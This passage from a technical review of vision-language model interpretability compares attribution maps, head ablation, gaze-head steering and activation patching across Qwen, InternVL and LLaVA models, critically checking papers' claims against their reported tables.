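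Each cell's score is its row's score multiplied by its column's, so a cell in a row that scores 0.9 gets 0.72 if its column scores 0.8 and 0.09 if its column scores 0.1. An 8 × 8 map takes 16 runs of the model, whereas hiding the 64 cells one at a time takes 65, including one with the full image. Showing a strip alone tests whether that strip is enough for the answer, while hiding a cell tests whether the model needs it when the rest of the image is visible. In the hiding test, a second red bird would therefore mask the importance of the first.

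The evaluation used two tests. In the first, the model pointed to the object that a phrase described, and the score was the chance that a map ranked the cell under that point above a random cell. The second was the deletion test with eight greyed-out cells. The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-4B. In it, "relevance" is the gradient-weighted method of Chefer and colleagues. TAM explains a word the model has written, so it ran under slightly different conditions.

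| Map | Agreement with the model's pointing | Answers changed, TextVQA | Answers changed, GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap | 0.824 | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Hiding one cell at a time | 0.649 | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| Relevance | 0.656 | 36.8% | 17.1% |
| TAM | 0.693 | 33.2% | 8.8% |
| Raw attention, best layer | 0.380 | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Attention rollout | 0.457 | 9.5% | 3.4% |
| Random | 0.486 | 8.2% | 4.5% |

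The deletion results are better evidence than agreement with the model's pointing, which compares two ways of asking the model where something is. Neither has to match how the model answered another question. The deletion results also show that the older method of hiding one cell at a time does nearly as well as AnswerMap. In three larger models, the two methods were within one percentage point of each other on TextVQA, so AnswerMap's main advantage there is that it needs a quarter as many runs.

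The paper says that reliance on the image is "guaranteed by construction", because the strips differ only in what they show. The map does rely on the image, but the original answer may not. A model that says a banana is yellow because of the question's wording would still recognise the banana in its strips, and AnswerMap would highlight it. Only the deletion test can reveal that the answer didn't depend on the banana. The multiplication also creates false bright spots. If the relevant object appears at the top left and the bottom right, the map also lights up the top right and the bottom left.

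The same procedure showed that many of Qwen3-VL-4B's hallucinations depended on something in the picture. The model answered "yes" 4,006 times when asked whether an object was present, and 223 of these answers were false. Deleting the region that AnswerMap highlighted changed 41.0% of the correct "yes" answers and 69.5% of the false ones, compared with 1.4% and 11.2% for random regions. The model had presumably misclassified something else as the object, and a faithful map should highlight whatever it misclassified.

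### Where raw attention does better

Raw attention did badly in most, but not all, of these comparisons. In the table above, when the model had to read text, deleting the cells with the most attention changed more than twice as many answers as deleting random cells. On GQA, where the questions concern objects and their relations, it changed slightly fewer answers than random deletion. Results also varied by model. Attention's agreement with the model's pointing was 0.634 for Qwen3-VL-8B, the strongest result on that model among the methods compared with AnswerMap, but below chance for the 4B version.

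Wahba and colleagues' full results vary in a similar way. On ImageNet photographs, where the word to explain was a class name, raw attention in Qwen3-VL-8B had a deletion score of 0.18, far below TAM's 0.62 and DEX-AR's 0.68. But on the VQAv2 questions, raw attention had better deletion scores than both methods in four of the six models. In LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B it also beat WISH, by 0.71 to 0.70. Much of the evidence for the newer methods therefore comes from captions and class names, and it is weaker for the short answers to questions that many attention studies examine.

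According to *AnswerMap*, *Visual Attention Faithfulness in Vision-Language Models Is Heterogeneous* (Song et al., 2026) concludes that the faithfulness of attention varies with the input, and that often no single attended region is necessary for the answer. We would expect this when several regions each hold enough evidence. Hiding them one at a time would then make the map look unfaithful even if the model had used them all.

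*Decompose, Look, and Reason* reported a large drop in accuracy after hiding attended regions, but its model's attention differs from that of ordinary attention heads. A separate module with its own cross-attention layers collects visual information for each reasoning step and inserts it into the text. Part of the training reward depended on matching the model's attention to a map from another vision-language model. The test questions were also hard to answer without the right part of the image. Attention can therefore be a good guide to what an answer depends on when designers build and train it for that purpose, but the result doesn't show how faithful the maps of ordinary attention heads are.

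## Switching heads off to see what the model needs

To find out whether a model needs particular attention heads, researchers switch them off and measure how much worse the model performs. Hiding part of an image can show that an answer depends on that part, but not which heads the information passed through.

### Blocking a head's view or deleting its output

A head can still use the text after masking blocks its attention to the image. Many papers also use "masking" for the more drastic step of deleting everything the head adds to the residual stream.

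The difference shows up in the small head from the first section, which answered "What colour is the bird?" with two image tokens and one word in view:

| Intervention | Weights | Head's output |
|---|---|---|
| None | Bird 0.67, sky 0.24, "colour" 0.09 | (0.85, 0.42) |
| Masking the image tokens | "colour" 1.00 | (2, 2) |
| Deleting the output | No longer matter | (0, 0) |

Deleting the head removes its work on the text as well as on the image. If the head also copies words from the question, the answer may get worse even though the model never needed the head's information about the bird. Masking avoids this problem, but it pushes all the weight onto the remaining word, which in this example makes the head's output larger. Later layers may process the result poorly because this head rarely produces such a vector. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large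 Vision-Language Models* therefore replaces the image tokens' keys and values with average ones, so that the head still receives image-like input but nothing about this picture.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?*, tried both kinds of intervention on the same heads. They hid one fact or picture in a long document of text and images and asked Qwen3-VL-8B about it. Deleting the 58 heads that attended most from the question to the hidden item caused severe failures. Accuracy also fell substantially when they only blocked those heads from passing information from the hidden item to the question and answer tokens. The second result is more useful because it links the drop in accuracy to reading the hidden item. Most of the studies below only delete or rescale a head's whole output.

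### Visual retrieval heads

*Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* looks for the heads a model needs to locate an object. The model receives a photograph and a phrase that identifies one object, and writes the coordinates of a box around that object. A box is judged correct by the same rule as for the localization heads. The researchers scored every head on 200 RefCOCO photographs, deleted the outputs of the top-ranked heads, and tested the model on the other 8,611.

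The general scoring formula described earlier has eight variants, because it involves three choices with two options each. The query tokens can come from the question or the answer, the score can use the region sum or the most-attended patch, and the results across photographs can be averaged or counted. The researchers judged variants by how much deleting the top-ranked heads damaged the model, and published results for four. Their default uses answer tokens, the sum and the average, and each of the other three changes one of these. The table gives the percentage of correct boxes after deleting 20 heads.

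| Model | Intact | Random heads | Default | Question tokens | Most-attended patch | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.1 | 86.0 | 7.5 | 7.7 | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.3 | 91.1 | 20.4 | 51.1 | 33.6 | 22.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 93.6 | 92.5 | 8.8 | 15.8 | 7.9 | 9.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 90.5 | 88.9 | 32.0 | 45.7 | 64.0 | 37.6 |

The paper concludes that the choice of query tokens matters most, but this holds clearly in only two of the four models. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B all the variants did about equal damage, and in InternVL3.5-8B the way the weights were combined mattered more. The ranking also changes with the number of heads deleted. With 50 deleted, heads chosen from question tokens did more damage than the default in Qwen3-VL-8B (7.2% correct against 9.3%) and InternVL3.5-8B (10.4% against 17.0%). The default is a sensible choice for 20 heads, but probably not the best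 in general.

The main result doesn't depend on these details. The researchers repeated the default procedure on seven more models, bringing the total to eleven. These models use language models from eight families. Deleting the top 20 heads lowered accuracy by at least 56 percentage points in every model. The largest drop is 80 points according to the abstract, but the table lists a drop of 85 for InternVL3-8B. Deleting 20 random heads lowered accuracy by at most 5 points in ten of the models and by 8 in the other. Twenty heads are 1.7% of all heads in Qwen3-VL-8B and 2.6% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

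The researchers call the top-ranked heads visual retrieval heads. In four models, they also deleted Kang and colleagues' localization heads and Baek and colleagues' OCR heads, and each deletion damaged the boxes less than deleting the visual retrieval heads did. The localization heads' attention maps are good enough to draw boxes from, so a head can locate an object well without being one of the heads the model needs most to write the coordinates itself.

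Accuracy falls unevenly as heads are deleted. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, deleting the top five visual retrieval heads lowered it from 86.2% to 79.3%, and deleting the next five as well lowered it to 9.7%. The second five may be able to compensate for the loss of the first, or they may matter more than their attention scores suggest. Deleting only the second five would help distinguish between these explanations.

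### Wrong boxes in the right format

Deleting heads can lower a model's accuracy at finding things in images even if those heads don't specialise in that task, because some heads matter for almost everything a model does. Without a head that keeps track of the question, for example, a model would fail at arithmetic and translation as well as at locating objects.

The format of the wrong answers therefore matters. After losing its visual retrieval heads, Qwen2.5-VL-7B still wrote valid coordinates in nearly every case, but the box was in the wrong place. In another example, a model that had correctly called a bicycle purple wrote, with the heads deleted, that the bicycle was "not clearly visible in the image". In both examples, the model had not broken down altogether but had lost something related to the picture.

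However, a model could write four numbers between brackets even after losing much of its ability to understand the phrase or compare objects. Testing the altered model on difficult text-only questions would be a better check on whether the damage is confined to vision.

The researchers also tested the same heads on seven other benchmarks, where the model doesn't write boxes. The table gives accuracy before and after deletion for counting and for two sets of spatial questions, one about object sizes.

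| Model | Counting (CountBenchQA) | Spatial (CV-Bench) | Object size (SpatialRGPT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 83.9 → 61.5 | 75.1 → 53.3 | 36.1 → 21.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 88.4 → 74.5 | 87.6 → 68.7 | 50.8 → 22.9 |
| InternVL3-8B | 81.3 → 60.1 | 85.9 → 69.3 | 50.0 → 38.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 78.0 → 65.2 | 80.3 → 68.6 | 50.4 → 41.0 |

Deleting random heads changed these scores by less than 5 points, so the visual retrieval heads do more than help to write coordinates. The researchers infer a general mechanism for finding what a phrase refers to. That is plausible, but we would also expect damage across many tasks if the heads were simply important in general. The drops are much smaller than for boxes. Models that could hardly place a box still counted correctly at least 60% of the time, so counting must rely partly on other heads or need less exact information about position.

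### Models that share a language model

InternVL3-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B use the same language model but different vision encoders and training. Of their top 20 visual retrieval heads on RefCOCO, 15 have the same layer and head numbers. Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, which also share a language model, have 18 in common.

With so much overlap, a model is bound to do worse when it loses the heads found in its partner. The effect was most striking in a third pair, built on Llama-3. LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B fell from 85.8% to 5.8% without the heads found in Magma-8B, and to 5.0% without its own. Magma-8B fell from 68.8% to 0.0% without LLaVA-NeXT's heads, and to 7.8% without its own. So a model's own 20 top-ranked heads aren't always the 20 whose removal lowers its score most.

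The overlap agrees with Bi and colleagues' evidence that such heads come largely from the language model. Li and colleagues' results on text also support this. They compared Qwen3-VL-8B with Qwen3-8B, the text-only model it came from, and found that 46 of the 58 heads most involved in retrieving text were the same in both.

Sun, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Insights into Functional Sparsity in Multimodal LLMs via CoRe Heads*, conclude the opposite. They found that important heads are distributed differently in Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-OneVision "despite sharing the Qwen backbone", and infer that the pattern doesn't come from the language model. But the two models use different generations of Qwen, with different numbers of layers and heads, so the comparison is weak evidence about models that share a language model.

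### Heads that attend from the question

Sun and colleagues define context-aware retrieval (CoRe) heads as those with the most attention from the question's tokens to the region that holds the answer. Visual retrieval heads are identified by attention from the answer's tokens instead. They ranked heads on four datasets covering photographs, videos and long documents, and the rankings agreed well, with rank correlations from 0.79 to 0.92 between datasets. About 30 heads in Qwen3-VL-4B ranked in the top 5% on all four.

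They then switched heads off and tested the models on long documents. Switching off each model's top five CoRe heads lowered Qwen3-VL-4B's score from about 45.3 to 27.0 and LLaVA-OneVision's from 16.4 to 10.6. The abstract describes this as removing the top 5% of heads, but the experiment removed five. With 30 heads off, both models scored below 7. Switching off the lowest-ranked heads did less damage than switching off random ones.

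Sun and colleagues also let only the top CoRe heads attend to the whole input while the model processed the prompt, and restricted other heads mostly to nearby tokens. With full attention in just 4.3% of its heads, Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 64.8 on questions about long videos, compared with 65.8 for the normal model, and processed the prompt 2.2 times as fast. The model evidently doesn't need most of its heads to attend far back in the input for these questions. But the restricted heads still processed nearby tokens, so the result doesn't mean that 4.3% of the heads are enough. The main comparison also doesn't include a version with full attention in an equal number of random heads, which might have done nearly as well.

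Random heads are not always harmless. When Li and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-8B on two sets of questions about long documents, they deleted all the heads that ranked in the top 5% on any of four retrieval tasks:

| Questions | Intact | Random heads deleted | Retrieval heads deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLongBench-Doc | 48.2 | 32.2 | 5.7 |
| SlideVQA | 71.2 | 52.6 | 8.9 |

Deleting random heads also caused a drop of 16 points on the first set, so about 26 of the 42.5 points lost there depend on which heads were deleted. On the hidden-item task, deleting the retrieval heads also did more damage than deleting random heads from the same layers.

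The result also depends on how many heads are deleted. Li and colleagues report that the model kept much of its ability to retrieve information after losing the top 1% of these heads, while losing the top 10% often made it repeat the same phrase until it reached the length limit. Deleting too few heads can miss a real dependence because others make up for the loss. If so many are deleted that the model is badly damaged, a low score is no longer evidence about retrieval.

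### Choosing heads by their contents

The heads discussed so far were identified by where they attend. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*, identified heads by their outputs instead. They built a dataset called CogVision by having GPT-4.1 split 1,409 questions about images into 5,744 simpler steps, which human annotators checked. Each step has one of eight labels, such as recognising basic visual features, recalling a fact or doing arithmetic.

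Jiang and colleagues trained a simple classifier for each head and each label to tell from the head's output whether the model was working on that kind of step. Fewer than 7% of the heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached an accuracy above 90% for any label. Choi and colleagues noted in their work on sinks that a model may not use information that a classifier can read from its heads. Jiang and colleagues therefore took the best 10% of heads for each label and multiplied their value vectors by 0.001, which nearly eliminates those heads' output.

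Suppressing the selected heads often left scores far lower than suppressing random heads did. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the score for inference steps was 1.3% with the selected heads suppressed and 85.3% with random ones suppressed. For arithmetic, the scores were 0% and 65.9%. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the scores for basic visual features were 30.0% and 83.2%. But for 11 of the 48 combinations of model and label, the difference was not statistically significant.

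Scores close to zero could also mean that the model stopped functioning rather than lost one skill. In one published example, the altered model answered a question about a road sign with "Your answer here", which is filler text rather than a wrong answer. The visual retrieval heads look more specialised, because the models that lost them still answered in the requested format.

Jiang and colleagues then suppressed the heads for recognising objects and scenes on 200 questions from OK-VQA, which combines images with general knowledge. They suppressed the arithmetic heads on 200 questions from CLEVR-Math, which involves adding and removing simple objects.

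| Model | OK-VQA | CLEVR-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 54 → 7 | 94 → 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55 → 55 | 70 → 59 |
| InternVL3-2B | 46 → 44 | 20 → 29 |
| InternVL3-8B | 51 → 53 | 93 → 13 |
| Gemma 3n E2B | 21 → 18 | 14 → 14 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 20 → 21 | 14 → 13 |

The paper describes a significant drop across all models, but its table doesn't support this. On OK-VQA, only the smallest Qwen model lost more than 3 points. The Gemma models' accuracy on CLEVR-Math was already too low to fall much, but the larger Qwen and InternVL models had room to fall on OK-VQA and didn't. Either these questions don't need the selected heads, or other heads took over.

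Strengthening the heads had small effects. The researchers shifted each selected head's output slightly, in the direction from its average on incorrectly answered steps to its average on correctly answered ones. InternVL3-8B's accuracy at recalling visual knowledge rose from 88.5% to 91.7%, or three more correct answers out of 96. Most other changes on CogVision were between −3 and +6 points. Gains this small are weak evidence that the heads perform the functions they are labeled with.

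### Choosing heads by the words they write

Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Head Pursuit*, rank heads by the words their outputs favour. Each word in a model's vocabulary has a direction in the residual stream, and moving along it raises that word's score. To look for colour heads, they collect a head's outputs on many examples as the rows of a matrix $H$, and the directions of colour words as the rows of $D_c$. They then search for the coefficients $W$ that come closest to

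$$H \approx W D_c$$

The procedure adds one word at a time, usually up to 50. A head's score is the share of the variation in $H$ that the colour words reproduce.

Basile and colleagues multiply the selected heads' outputs by −1 to suppress a concept and by 5 to promote it. Reversing a head has a larger effect than switching it off. Suppose "red" scores 4, with one head contributing 1 of that, and "blue" scores 2.5. Switching the head off lowers "red" to 3, which still beats "blue", but reversing it lowers "red" to 2, so the answer becomes "blue". A change after reversal therefore shows that the head can influence the answer, but doesn't show that the model needs it.

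According to the abstract, editing as few as 1% of the heads is enough. That figure fits the experiments on Mistral-7B, a text-only model, where reversing 8 heads (0.8%) noticeably lowered performance on questions whose answer is a country and had less effect on other questions. The tests on LLaVA-NeXT-7B used more heads. Reversing 16 removed nearly all colour words from its captions of photographs, while a standard measure of caption quality stayed above 80% of its original value. For instance, "A small dachshund wearing a pink sweater" became "A small dachshund wearing a sweater". Amplifying 32 heads raised the number of colour words by more than 60%. The researchers compared each result with ten sets of random heads from the same layers.

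This selectivity is good evidence against general breakdown, because the altered model still recognises the dog and the sweater. It is weaker evidence about how the model uses the image, because a head that helps produce "pink" may get the colour from the image tokens or from a text token that already contains it, and reversing the head's whole output affects both.

Reversing 32 heads seriously damaged image classification performance on all six datasets tested. Reversing 16 hardly changed performance on one of them, a set of textures. Basile and colleagues suggest that the model has more spare heads for recognising textures.

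### When removing a head changes nothing

If switching off a head changes nothing, the head may still be useful, because another head may carry the same information. Suppose that heads A and B both pass on the fact that the picture shows a dog, and either is enough for the right answer. Switching off either one alone changes nothing, so testing them one at a time suggests that both are useless. The model gets the answer wrong only when both are off.

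*Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* reports an experiment in which researchers asked ten models to name the main object in a photograph and blocked heads from receiving information about the image. For 80% of the photographs, no single head in LLaVA-1.5-7B accounted for more than 5% of the effect on the answer's score.

Their solution, head attribution, blocks many different groups of heads and fits a linear model to the results:

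$$\hat{\pi}(x) = x^\top\theta + b$$

The vector $x$ has a 1 for every intact head and a 0 for every blocked one. The predicted score of the right answer is $\hat{\pi}(x)$, on a scale where 0 is the actual score with all heads blocked and 1 is the actual score with none blocked. The coefficients $\theta$ estimate each head's contribution. In the example with two heads, the true score is 1 unless both are blocked. If all four combinations count equally, the fitted coefficients for A and B are 0.5 each, although blocking either head alone does not change the score.

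A straight-line formula explained at least 77% of the variation in the score on average in every model, even though it can't capture a case where A matters only when B is missing. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the coefficients also changed little when the researchers reworded the question.

They then used the coefficients to test how many heads are enough and how many the model can lose. In one test, they blocked every head and restored the most important ones until the score reached 0.8. In the other, they left every head intact and blocked the most important ones until the score fell below 0.2. Blocking took considerably more heads than restoring, and the gap was wider in larger models. A few heads can therefore be enough to name the object without being necessary, because others can do the same job. By contrast, losing 20 heads was nearly always disastrous for the boxes. Naming the main object is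 easier and can be done in more ways, and blocking a head's attention to the image is also milder than deleting its output.

In head attribution, a head's coefficient estimates its effect on the answer. Across heads, this coefficient did not correlate significantly with total attention weight on the image. In the LLaVA models, many early heads attend strongly to the image but contribute almost nothing to the answer. This fits Wahba and colleagues' finding that heads selected by total attention to the image had much less effect than heads selected with WISH.

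Attention did better at identifying which image tokens mattered. The researchers estimated each token's contribution in the same way, by removing many groups of tokens, and compared the results with the effect-weighted attention maps described earlier. In LLaVA-1.5-7B the correlation was 0.70. Many tokens with high attention still contributed little, and some that contributed a lot were in the background.

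## Redirecting heads to see whether the answer follows

Deleting a head can show that a model needs it, and steering its attention towards another part of the image can show whether the answer shifts to that part. Gandikota and Bau steered the gaze heads of Qwen3-VL-8B, which are heads whose attention tracks the part of the image the model is describing.

### Six panels in a row

It is rarely clear which region of a photograph a model should attend to as it writes a given word, so Gandikota and Bau used comic strips with six panels side by side. They built 500 strips from consecutive panels of published comics to find the heads, and generated another 500 with an image model for the steering tests. They prompted the image model for a different action and setting in every panel so that a judge could match an answer to one panel.

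They first looked for the layers involved. They printed a random letter on each panel and asked the model for the letter on a given panel, such as the second, with and without an instruction to read the comic in reverse. The average difference between the two runs' residual streams gave a "reverse" direction for each layer. Adding this direction during a normal run made the model count from the right, but only when it was added in layers 20 to 28. Directions for the other 719 panel orders worked much less well (about 40%, against 91.3% for reversal), although the model followed every order when the prompt spelled it out. A fixed direction therefore couldn't explain how the model finds panel 4 on request, so they turned to the heads.

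For each strip, they asked what was happening in the first panel from the left, then in the second, and so on. Each time they recorded how much weight the last token of the prompt gave to each panel. A head's gaze score is

$$\text{gaze score} = \frac{a_1 + a_2 + a_3 + a_4 + a_5 + a_6}{6}$$

where $a_k$ is the total weight that the head puts on panel $k$ when the question is about panel $k$, averaged over the strips.

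These are raw weights, so each is a share of the head's total attention, including its attention to text. Suppose head A puts 0.30 on the panel in question and 0.02 on each of the other five, while head B puts 0.006 on that panel and nothing on the others. Their gaze scores are 0.30 and 0.006. Rescaling each head's image weights to sum to 1 would give 0.75 for head A and 1 for head B, so head B would rank first even though it puts almost no attention on the image.

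The raw score also has a weakness, because a head can get a positive score even if its attention doesn't change with the question. If a head puts all its weight on the image and divides it the same way for every question, its six entries add up to 1 and its score is 1/6, or about 0.17. A head that follows the question but puts only 0.10 on the correct panel each time, and nothing on the others, scores lower, at 0.10. Only a score above 0.17 guarantees that the attention moves with the question. Most of the 1,152 heads scored 0.05 or less, and a few scored above 0.5. Gandikota and Bau kept the top 100, which are concentrated in layers 20 to 28.

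They then had the model describe whole strips, without asking about any particular panel, and plotted the value-weighted attention of these 100 heads as it wrote. The plot looks like a staircase, because attention stays on panel 1 while the model describes it, then jumps to panel 2 within a few tokens of the text moving on. When the prompt asked for the panels in reverse, the attention moved through them in reverse too. A hundred random heads showed no such pattern. But the plot would look much the same whether the attention guided the words or followed them.

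### Forcing the heads onto one panel

To find out, Gandikota and Bau steered the gaze heads by adding a number $\delta$ to the scores of the target panel's image tokens before the softmax and subtracting it from those of the other panels. They left the scores of text tokens unchanged. The table shows the effect on a head that attends to three tokens. Their original scores are 1 for the target panel, 2 for another panel and 2 for a word of the question.

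| $\delta$ | Weight on target panel | Weight on other panel | Weight on text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The main experiments used a $\delta$ of 10,000, which is effectively infinite. At that value, steering does more than switch a head from one panel to another, because the softmax also takes the weight off the text and leaves the head attending only to the target panel. The paper describes attention to text as untouched, but that is true only of the scores before the softmax.

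The main test used the question "What is the main action or event happening in this comic strip?" Each of the six panels in the 500 strips was the target once, which gave 3,000 answers. A language model, Claude Sonnet, judged which panel each answer described best, and incoherent answers counted as misses. With the 100 gaze heads steered, 83.1% of the answers matched the target panel, compared with 16.7% expected from guessing. In one strip, the unsteered answer to a similar question was "Cat discovers treasure map". Steering toward panel 3 changed it to "Cat explores underwater", and steering toward panel 6 changed it to "Cat explores space". When the question was about "this panel", without specifying which, 79.4% of answers matched the target.

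The 83.1% is the best result in three separate sweeps, which varied the number of heads, the size of $\delta$ and the wording of the question. Steering 75 heads gave 76.3% and steering 125 gave 79.4%. Lowering $\delta$ to 10 gave 79.8%, and the worst of five wordings gave 64.7%. All the sweeps used the test strips, so the figure for new strips would probably be somewhat lower, but still far above chance.

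Steering 100 random heads from layers 20 to 35 gave 14.6%. The scoring counted an answer as a miss if it was nearly identical to the unsteered one, so heads with no effect would have scored 0 rather than at chance. The random heads must therefore have changed many answers, mostly without moving them to the target. The result also depends on which heads are drawn. Control heads drawn from below the median gaze score reached 38.6%, and Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, later found that random heads from the same layers could steer as well as selected ones.

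Steering all 1,152 heads produced junk output and scored 0.9%. With every head forced to attend to one panel, none could attend to the question or to the words already written, so this failure is weak evidence that the gaze heads are special.

### Longer descriptions and photographs

Gandikota and Bau also redirected the gaze heads while the model was writing, pointing them at a new panel every 50 tokens of a 300-token description. They scrambled the order so that no panel was in its usual place. The rank correlation between this schedule and the order in which the model described the panels was 0.87. When they steered random heads instead, the correlation was slightly negative, because the model described the strip from left to right as usual.

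In one published example, the model numbered its descriptions 1, 2, 3 as usual, but their content followed the scrambled schedule. The numbering therefore seems to depend on something other than the gaze heads.

The correlation depends on the judging method. A second judge, which saw the whole description but not the schedule, matched 71.1% of the 50-token stretches to the scheduled panel, and the correlation fell to 0.59. The corresponding figures for random heads were 16.4% and −0.14, so the effect is clear either way. In an online demonstration by Gandikota and Bau, the attention of ten heads in the smaller Qwen3-VL-2B follows the user's cursor across a strip, and the text changes subject mid-sentence.

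The heads found with comics also worked on ordinary photographs. For 23,452 objects in the COCO dataset, the researchers steered the gaze heads to the box around each object and asked the model for the main object in "this part of the image". The table gives the percentage of answers that named the right kind of object.

| Object size | Gaze heads steered | Random heads steered |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 80.3 | 36.6 |
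| Medium | 76.2 | 19.4 |
| Small | 61.7 | 18.6 |
| All | 76.5 | 25.9 |

The random heads probably did best on large objects because a model asked about an unspecified part of a photograph tends to name the most prominent thing in it. Answers also only had to name the right category, so "person" counted as correct even if the model was describing a different person. Neither of these explains the gap of about 50 points between the two sets of heads. The result for small objects is less general because excluding boxes under 750 pixels in area removed four fifths of those objects.

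### Models that barely follow

The same search and intervention gave very different results in other models. Gandikota and Bau tried several numbers of heads in each model, and the table gives the best result.

| Model | Heads steered | Gaze heads (%) | Random heads (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 10 | 68.6 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 75 | 72.9 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 100 | 83.1 | 14.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 500 | 70.2 | 12.0 |
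| Ovis1.5-8B | 100 | 68.7 | 13.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 90 | 66.2 | 0.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 140 | 62.7 | 31.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 160 | 39.0 | 13.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 100 | 35.3 | 26.7 |
| Bunny-3B | 10 | 8.3 | 0.0 |

The results from the random-head controls need careful interpretation. In Qwen2-VL-7B, steering random heads scored zero because it turned nearly every answer into junk, so the score doesn't show that those heads would fail to redirect a working model. In InternVL3.5-8B, steering 50 random heads worked better than steering 50 gaze heads (40.7% against 36.0%), and gaze heads did better only in larger sets.

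The paper concludes that the LLaVA models and Bunny have no comparable gaze mechanism. This fits Bunny, whose score is below chance partly because a quarter of its answers were incoherent, but it is too strong for LLaVA-1.5-13B, where the gaze heads scored 25 points higher than the random ones.

Image size may also have affected the results. Several of these models normally crop an image to a square, which would have removed about five of the six panels, so the researchers squeezed each strip into a square instead. In LLaVA-1.5, each panel was then only four image tokens wide. A model that can't make out the squeezed panels would score badly whatever its heads do. But panels were even narrower in InternVL3.5, at two or three tokens, and steering still worked.

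Gandikota and Bau offer another explanation as a hypothesis. They report that the vision encoder was trained along with the language model in Ovis, Qwen2-VL and InternVL3.5, but kept frozen in the LLaVA models and Bunny. A frozen encoder, originally trained to match whole images with captions, may produce image tokens that are too vague about location for a few heads to pick out a panel. They find Bunny especially suggestive because its frozen encoder is a SigLIP, the same kind that was trained in Ovis.

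However, LLaVA-NeXT seems to be in the wrong group. The model's announcement (LLaVA, 2024) lists the "full model" as trained in the second stage, and a later LLaVA post gives the vision encoder a learning rate one-tenth of the language model's. That would make LLaVA-NeXT a counterexample, because its encoder was trained but its gaze heads beat random ones by less than 9 points. The suggested mechanism also fits poorly with LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose localization heads found objects well enough to produce accurate boxes.

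A proper test would be to train the same encoder and language model on the same data twice, once with the encoder frozen, and look for gaze heads in both versions. *Efficient Multimodal Learning from Data-centric Perspective* (2024), which introduced Bunny, reports such a pair, built from SigLIP and the language model Phi-2. The two versions scored almost the same on ordinary benchmarks (62.5 and 62.6 on GQA, for example). If steering worked only in the version with the trained encoder, that would be good evidence for the hypothesis. The Bunny paper describes the encoder as fully tuned in one passage and frozen by default in another, so it would be worth confirming which version of Bunny-3B the steering experiment used.

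### Heads chosen by other criteria

Gandikota and Bau compared gaze heads with localization heads and "image heads" by applying the same intervention to each set in Qwen3-VL-8B. Deng and Yang had selected the image heads because they attend to the image unusually strongly compared with other heads in the same layer. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the target panel.

| Number steered | Gaze heads | Image heads | Localization heads | Random heads |
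|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45.3 | 10.0 | 24.3 | 9.8 |
| 50 | 63.2 | 36.2 | 41.7 | 15.7 |
| 100 | 83.1 | 69.0 | 60.2 | 14.6 |
| 200 | 73.0 | 58.2 | 58.8 | 13.5 |

Only 13 heads are in all three top-100 sets. We would expect fewer than one by chance, so the criteria overlap somewhat, but they mostly select different heads. The gaze heads' advantage is largest when few heads are steered, which supports the researchers' view that tracking is a better criterion than the amount or compactness of attention.

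The comparison may be unfair to localization heads, though. To select them, the researchers averaged each head's maps over all six panel questions, which erases any movement of attention from panel to panel, and then measured how compact the attention was. Kang and colleagues had measured compactness separately for each image.

The 69.0% for image heads also suggests that gaze heads aren't the only ones that control the answer, since 57 of those 100 image heads are not among the top 100 gaze heads. But the 43 that are may account for most of the effect. Steering only the other 57 would test this.

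### Controlling an answer and producing it

Steering tests whether redirecting certain heads is sufficient to change the output. In Qwen3-VL-8B, redirecting 100 heads changes which panel the model describes, while the rest of the model runs as usual. This is much better evidence that these heads can affect the output than the staircase plot is.

Changing the answer by steering the gaze heads doesn't show that the model normally relies on these heads alone. Suppose that in an ordinary run the gaze heads add 1 to the score for "treasure map" and other heads add 2. Steering then locks the gaze heads onto the underwater panel at full weight, and they add 5 to the score for "underwater". The answer changes, although the gaze heads had supplied only a third of the original score. Cutting them off from the image would leave "treasure map" with 2 points, which might still be the highest score. In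 a later experiment with letters inside shapes, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, found that 88.2% of answers survived when they cut off a smaller set of gaze heads from the image.

With a gentler intervention ($\delta = 1$), which stays closer to how the model normally works, 33.2% of answers followed the gaze heads to the target, compared with 4.5% for random heads. The gaze heads can therefore influence the answer at this strength, but much of the 83.1% depends on pushing them far harder than an ordinary question would.

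A model may also use the heads even when redirecting them fails to steer its answer. In LLaVA-NeXT, information about a panel might reach the answer through many more heads than the experiment redirected. The other heads would then keep supplying the original content, even if the redirected heads normally help supply it.

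## Copying activity between runs to trace the path from image to answer

Steering can show that redirecting attention heads changes an answer, but not what information those heads pass on in an ordinary run. A head that attends to a panel might pass on the panel's contents or only its position. Activation patching, which copies an internal value from one run into another, can distinguish these cases.

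### Choosing the two inputs

In the usual set-up, the model answers correctly in a clean run, and a changed input makes it answer differently in a corrupted run. If copying a head's output from the clean run into the corrupted one moves the answer back, that output carried something the answer depends on. A common measure is the change in the gap between two answers' scores:

$$\text{effect} = (s'_{\text{puppy}} - s'_{\text{goat}}) - (s^{*}_{\text{puppy}} - s^{*}_{\text{goat}})$$

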